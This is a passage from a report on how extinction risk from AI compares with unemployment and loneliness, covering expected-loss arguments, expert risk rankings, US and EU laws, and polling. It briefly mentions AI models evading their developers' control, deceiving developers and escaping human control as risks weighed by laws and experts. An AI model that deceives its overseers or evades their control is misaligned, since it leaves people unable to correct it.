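| A steady 8.2 billion people, with a 20% risk every century | 4.1 trillion | 41 million |
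| Bostrom's billion years | 10¹⁸ | 10 trillion |

The rival programme for workers saves 18 million. On Bostrom's figures, preventing extinction saves more than 500,000 times as many. On Thorstad's, the two are close enough that a better retraining scheme could save more. Counting future people puts preventing extinction ahead in both cases, but only Bostrom's figures make everything else negligible.

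Thorstad's calculation changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose a 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of life, or 160 centuries if the later risk is 0.01%. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad sees little reason to expect a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety, though he sets aside the argument that advanced AI might bring about that safety.

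*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very low probability of surviving a billion years. Even a small probability matters, because the average can depend almost entirely on the most optimistic case. Someone who is 99% sure that the risk of extinction will always be 20% a century, but gives a 1% chance to its always being one in a million, should expect humanity to last about 10,000 centuries, instead of the five they would expect if they were certain of the 20% risk. Thorstad has shown that an enormous future is doubtful, but he would need to show that it is almost impossible to make it irrelevant to expected loss.

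Shulman and Thornley object on political grounds to basing policy on the value of future generations. If the absence of those generations would be an overwhelming loss, governments should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. That might mean cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation. Voters would throw out any government that tried. Shulman and Thornley think policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much safety, with public support.

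### How the choice of whom to count can reverse the advice

Bostrom's own work shows how much depends on this choice. His 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive and assumes that superintelligence, if it went well, could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Their remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

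(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 more years instead of 40, the limit is 33%.

Extinction is still a terrible loss in this calculation, and an even larger one for people who might have lived for 1,400 years. But without the technology people die of old age, so forgoing it is also a great loss. Growiec and Prettner's planner, by contrast, would accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it was below 0.28%.

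When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall. The mathematician Olle Häggström is uneasy about politicians taking such calculations literally, as he was about an earlier one of Bostrom's. The worry is reasonable, because the 97% depends on a medical breakthrough that nobody has made, and a minister could quote the figure without mentioning that assumption.

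### When nobody knows the probabilities

Philosophers and economists speak of deep uncertainty when people can't agree on how to estimate a probability. Extinction from AI is a good example, because there are no past cases to count.

Bostrom argued in 2013 that a risk shouldn't be treated as negligible just because an analysis finds it to be tiny, since the analysis may be mistaken. Suppose a scientist calculates that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does, the real risk is about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible error. The same reasoning should make people doubt very high estimates, since a long argument that AI will almost certainly kill everyone could go wrong at many steps.

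Bostrom rejects planning for the worst case because extinction is always possible, so people would have to assume it was coming and simply enjoy the time left. A more practical approach is to find the probability above which extinction ranks as the greater risk. In the unemployment example that threshold is 0.055%, so the ranking is the same whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%.

Thresholds are less helpful for deciding how to spend money, because it is even harder to estimate how much spending would reduce a risk than to estimate the risk itself. An official can't tell whether a research grant has cut the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, by ten times as much or not at all. The grant might have raised it, if the research also made AI more capable. By contrast, a labour ministry can estimate the effect of a retraining course by comparing people who took it with people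 who didn't.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Ranking harms by expected loss also leads to strange choices when the stakes are large enough. Suppose one project is certain to save a million lives and another has a one in a billion chance of preventing human extinction. On Bostrom's count of 10¹⁶ future people, the second project has an expected value of 10 million lives, ten times that of the first, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call a willingness to keep making such bets "fanaticism", and many take it as a sign that something is wrong with maximising expected value.

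One remedy is to ignore any chance below some limit, such as one in a million, but then whether work counts depends on how it is divided. If a thousand people each remove a one in a billion chance of disaster, together they remove a one in a million chance. The rule would ignore each person's work but count the same work if it were treated as a single effort. Nobody has found a rule that avoids both problems.

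The objection has more force against some arguments about AI than others. If the chance of extinction is 1% or more, it isn't tiny, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. But the chance that one more grant or researcher would prevent extinction may be tiny. Jones, Shulman and Thornley mostly avoid the problem, because they consider large programmes and their arguments don't depend on astronomical numbers of future people.

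### Fairness to people harmed now

Adding up life-years leaves out who loses them and who is responsible. In the invented example, the loss of 180 million life-years could mean a mild setback for everyone on Earth or the ruin of a few million families, and many people would consider the second worse.

Some people might think that a company that profits from replacing workers owes them something, even if their loss is small compared with extinction. The company would still owe them even if it found a more efficient use for the money. Thorstad lists duties of this kind among the objections to putting the far future first.

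Bostrom's 97% also illustrates that a sum doesn't show how years of life are distributed. If 3% of people lived for 1,400 years and the rest died today, the average would be 42 years each, slightly more than 40. His inequality gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people, yet hardly anybody would accept the second.

Fairness can be a reason to develop AI sooner, rather than to slow it down or deal with its present harms first. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off makes an earlier launch of superintelligence more attractive, because people who are old or seriously ill could gain the most from new medicine and may not live to see it if the launch is delayed.

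In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead argues that reducing existential risk is the top global priority if it is right to add up benefits across everyone who might ever live and to be neutral about risk. If those assumptions are much too strong, other causes, such as health in poor countries, become more pressing. By the same reasoning, helping people whom AI has put out of work might also become more pressing.

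### When one harm feeds another

Some social harms also raise existential risk, so it is easy to count the same loss twice. Suppose the unemployment in the example accounts for 0.01 percentage points of a total extinction risk of 5%. That share is equivalent to about 33 million life-years. An analyst who includes those life-years in the harm from unemployment, and also counts the full 5% as harm from extinction, has counted them twice.

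A comparison of programmes, though, should include all the effects of each. If a programme that prevented a tenth of the unemployment also removed a tenth of the extra risk, it would save 18 million life-years directly and 3.3 million by making extinction less likely, about 21 million in all.

The probabilities of separate disasters don't simply add up either, because more than one could happen in the same century. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) and get about a 17% chance of at least one, not 18%.

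The amount worth paying to prevent two disasters can be less than the sum of the amounts worth paying to prevent each alone. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two disasters, each of which will halve future consumption unless people prevent it. When people face both, it is worth giving up to 40% of consumption to prevent either one alone, but only up to 60% to prevent both. If each costs 35% to prevent, preventing either one is worthwhile by itself, but the best choice is to prevent only one, because the first sacrifice leaves people poorer and makes the second harder to bear.

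So we can't set a total budget by adding Jones's 15.8% for AI to similar figures for pandemics and nuclear war. It also isn't always best to deal with the worst disaster first. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples with three disasters, the best choice is to prevent the two smaller ones and leave the largest.

### Which rankings hold up?

The ranking by expected loss is fairly robust. With the social harms in the invented example, extinction comes first for anyone who puts its chance above about 0.06%, even counting only people alive now. Counting future people too widens the gap, and Thorstad's objections reduce only that added amount. The ranking doesn't hold for people who think extinction is much less likely, or who think the social harms are tens of times larger than in the example. It also doesn't cover disempowerment that leaves people alive, and how bad that would be depends on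 how they would be treated.

The ranking of what to do next is sensitive to its assumptions. In the example, it changed with the cost of the programmes and with the choice of which future people to count, and it would change again if the safety programme turned out not to work. For the same reason, people who agree that extinction is the worst risk can reasonably spend their careers working to reduce unemployment or loneliness, especially if they know how.

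The claim that governments should spend more on reducing AI's catastrophic risks is less certain than the ranking by expected loss, but it doesn't depend on counting people not yet born. It fails if the risk is very low or if nobody can find useful ways to spend the money. Governments could learn more about whether useful projects exist by funding a range of them and measuring the results, which would cost a small fraction of the sums Jones discusses.

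Ranking one harm absolutely above the others is the worst approach. The AI researcher David Krueger thinks AI could more likely than not lead to human extinction. Krueger (2026) argues that preventing extinction should be "an overriding priority", since other efforts at resilience are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". But a parent who feeds a child during a year of unemployment has done some good even if everyone dies five years later. Krueger's main proposal, an international ban on building more powerful AI, also wouldn't stop a labour ministry from paying benefits.

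A high risk strengthens the case for prevention only if people can do something about it. *High risk, low reward* compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would be wiser to make their remaining time as happy as possible.

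## How do governments, experts and the public rank these risks?

One ranking lists AI as the world's most pressing problem, another as its fifth most severe risk, and a third as its thirtieth. The rankings are based on different questions and cover periods ranging from two years to the whole human future. None is a straightforward estimate of expected loss.

### Expert rankings

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 leaders and experts how severe 33 risks would be over the next two years and the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. No other risk rose as far between the two lists.

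The two-year list mostly covers dangers people can already see, with economic conflict between countries first and misinformation second. Someone who expects AI to escape human control in 2032 should leave AI off that list and put it near the top of the longer-term list. The World Economic Forum says respondents may also count AI's effects under other headings. Inequality, for example, came seventh on both lists, and AI could make it worse. A respondent who worries mainly about lost wages and faked videos could score inequality and misinformation highly and still leave AI near the bottom.

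80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, puts AI systems that seize power first on its list of pressing problems, followed by people who use AI to seize power, and then pandemics. The gradual surrender of control to AI ranks lower, and mass unemployment and loneliness aren't on the main list. The staff rank problems by where one more person would help most, so they may leave out an enormous problem if many people already work on it.

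The order also depends on values. The staff say that AI would stand out less for someone who gave less weight to future generations, or who doubted that AI will soon transform the world. Someone who also gave no weight to animals might put global health first. But AI would plausibly stay at the top for someone who cares only about people alive today, if human-level AI arrives by about 2030. The staff are "pretty sure" that the exact order is wrong somewhere. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that in June 2025 they removed "meta" problems, such as improving how institutions make decisions, because these are ways of solving the other problems.

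The AI Risk Repository, a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), allows a closer comparison of AI's different harms by sorting 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate these categories in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and could revise their own.

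For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They estimated that without new measures, dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, weapons and cyberattacks 21%, and concentration of power 18%. If governments and companies took cost-effective measures, the first two estimates fell to 12%. In that scenario, the experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than the 9% they gave misaligned AI.

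That result depends on a low threshold for catastrophe. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, as American agencies assume, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Unemployment could therefore qualify far more easily than a disease could. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. They also report that forecasters in tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, estimated only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030.

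The ratings also depend on who gave them. Experts rated only risks they said they knew about, and people who study a danger may be unusually worried by it. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and 66 in inequality and unemployment.

Relational harm falls mostly under "overreliance and unsafe use", which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines to include emotional dependence and weaker social ties. This category ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list. One possible reason is that the severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including property damage and loss of privacy, but not loneliness, so an expert who thought chatbots were harming friendships had no obvious way to record that.

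The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups risks into three categories but doesn't rank them. The categories are malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", meaning the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and on people's autonomy. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which covers evidence up to December 2025, has the strongest evidence for harms that are already happening, such as scams and cyberattacks. It judged that AI systems at the time couldn't yet escape human control. It also found no effect on overall employment, and signs of growing loneliness in only a small share of AI companion users. Scams would therefore rank well above loss of control by strength of evidence, but below it by severity. The report left out bias, privacy and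 environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, not because it judged those harms minor.

### Where legislators set the thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

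New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought the text close to that of California's law. Both laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists four "systemic risks" that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase for a quite different set of risks, including unemployment, so a politician who promises to tackle "systemic risks" from AI could mean either set.

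California and New York each have a law on companion chatbots. California's SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also issue a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is a machine and that the user should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York requires a similar procedure and, for users of any age, a reminder every three hours that they are not talking to a person. Violations carry penalties of up to $15,000 a day. China's rules for companion chatbots are stricter than either state's.

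| Law or code | Threshold for harm | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 15 days (360 hours), or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's after amendment | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks, with no number of deaths | 2 days (48 hours) for major disruption of infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
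| California SB 243 | No minimum number of victims | Yearly, from July 2027 |
| New York companion law | No minimum number of victims | None |

The deadlines in the first two rows also apply to some incidents well below the threshold for a catastrophe, such as a loss of control that injures one person.

A state can't fine a company after human extinction, so a useful law has to cover the smaller disasters that might come first. California's threshold of 50 deaths therefore doesn't mean that its legislators consider extinction no worse than a disaster that kills 50 people.

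The law's "single incident" requirement excludes more harm than its numerical threshold does. If a million people lost their jobs or their judgement because of AI over ten years, no one incident would reach the threshold, so the law largely excludes Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway. The July incident at the UK AI Security Institute probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident in California either, because nobody was hurt and the state's rule on deceptive models covers only models that deceive their developer outside a test.

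None of the five has a threshold for lost jobs. Labour law addresses some job losses. American employers above a certain size must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 New York's notice form has asked whether AI or automation was a reason. But firms have mostly just been hiring fewer young people, which requires no notice. Legislators can order a developer to test whether its model helps with bioweapons, but they would find it much harder to hold the developer responsible for hiring decisions at thousands of other companies.

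### How the question changes the public's answer

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that a much smaller share of people think extinction is likely, and an even smaller share consider AI a top issue.

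| What people answered | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| Likely that AI will cause human extinction | The Argument, May 29 to June 3, 2026, 3,008 registered voters | 27% |
| AI is one of the two most important issues | The Argument, same voters | 6% |

The different samples and the September warnings may explain some of the gap between 73% and 27%, but the wording of the questions probably explains more. People can be concerned about a house fire without thinking one is likely. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of such polls, notes that "how concerned" is ambiguous, because people may answer according to either how probable extinction seems or how bad it would be.

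Despite the headline, voters outside the 6% who named AI as a top issue may still care about it. They could choose only two issues, and someone who expects extinction may doubt that politicians can prevent it. But a quarter of all voters thought AI extinction likely and left AI off their list, so fewer than one in ten of those who expected extinction named AI. Most of the voters who did name AI must have had other reasons, and concern about jobs is an obvious possibility.

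Headlines can also change the meaning of a poll result. In mid-September, several outlets covered what seems to have been one Politico poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described this as fear, and the headline of Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further, although someone who sees a moderate risk isn't necessarily terrified.

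American public opinion on AI leans negative, but how strongly is less clear. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. But 37% took the middle option, and many of them would have chosen a side if Pew had not offered it.

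Many people also worry about jobs and relationships. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes a Pew survey from June 2026 in which worry about job losses had risen. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September Americans were hopeful about AI's scientific benefits but concerned about jobs, and wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

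In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and about two-thirds were concerned that people would give up human relationships for AI companions. As with extinction, fewer people expect harm to relationships than worry about it. In a Pew survey of 5,023 adults that June, half thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% thought it would make them better.

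Respondents to a survey by the polling company YouGov were much more likely to be concerned about everyday harms from technology than about extinction. Of those surveyed, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79% about its effect on children's development, while 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

The newest polls provide only limited evidence of how opinion changed in September. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. But Coxon's warning was about survival, so people could have taken it seriously without changing their minds about AI's effect on daily life.

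In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 American adults told YouGov (2023) they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. That comparison spans almost three years, so it can't show how much of the rise came after the resignation. At least some of it came earlier, since YouGov had already found extinction worries increasing in 2025. Over the same months, fewer people expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry, which suggests that the two fears don't simply rise and fall together.

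Americans and experts agree to some extent about which AI catastrophe to fear most. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Among the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks as their top concern, more than chose any other risk.

### The US president's position

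On September 14, 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Within three weeks he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. In the same speech, according to Bloomberg, he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

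Trump has moved from dismissing the danger to accepting some limits on AI, but he hasn't said he considers extinction likely. His condition about China suggests he still sees falling behind as the greater danger. Most Americans seem to want more limits than he is offering. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

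His administration had already treated harm to children differently from other risks. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a federal law that would override many of them, but not those on child safety. Under that plan, the protections for minors in California's companion law would probably survive, while SB 53 might not.

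Trump may suffer little politically for resisting AI rules that most people support, as long as few voters treat AI as a top issue. That could change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 became clear only after the Supreme Court did it.
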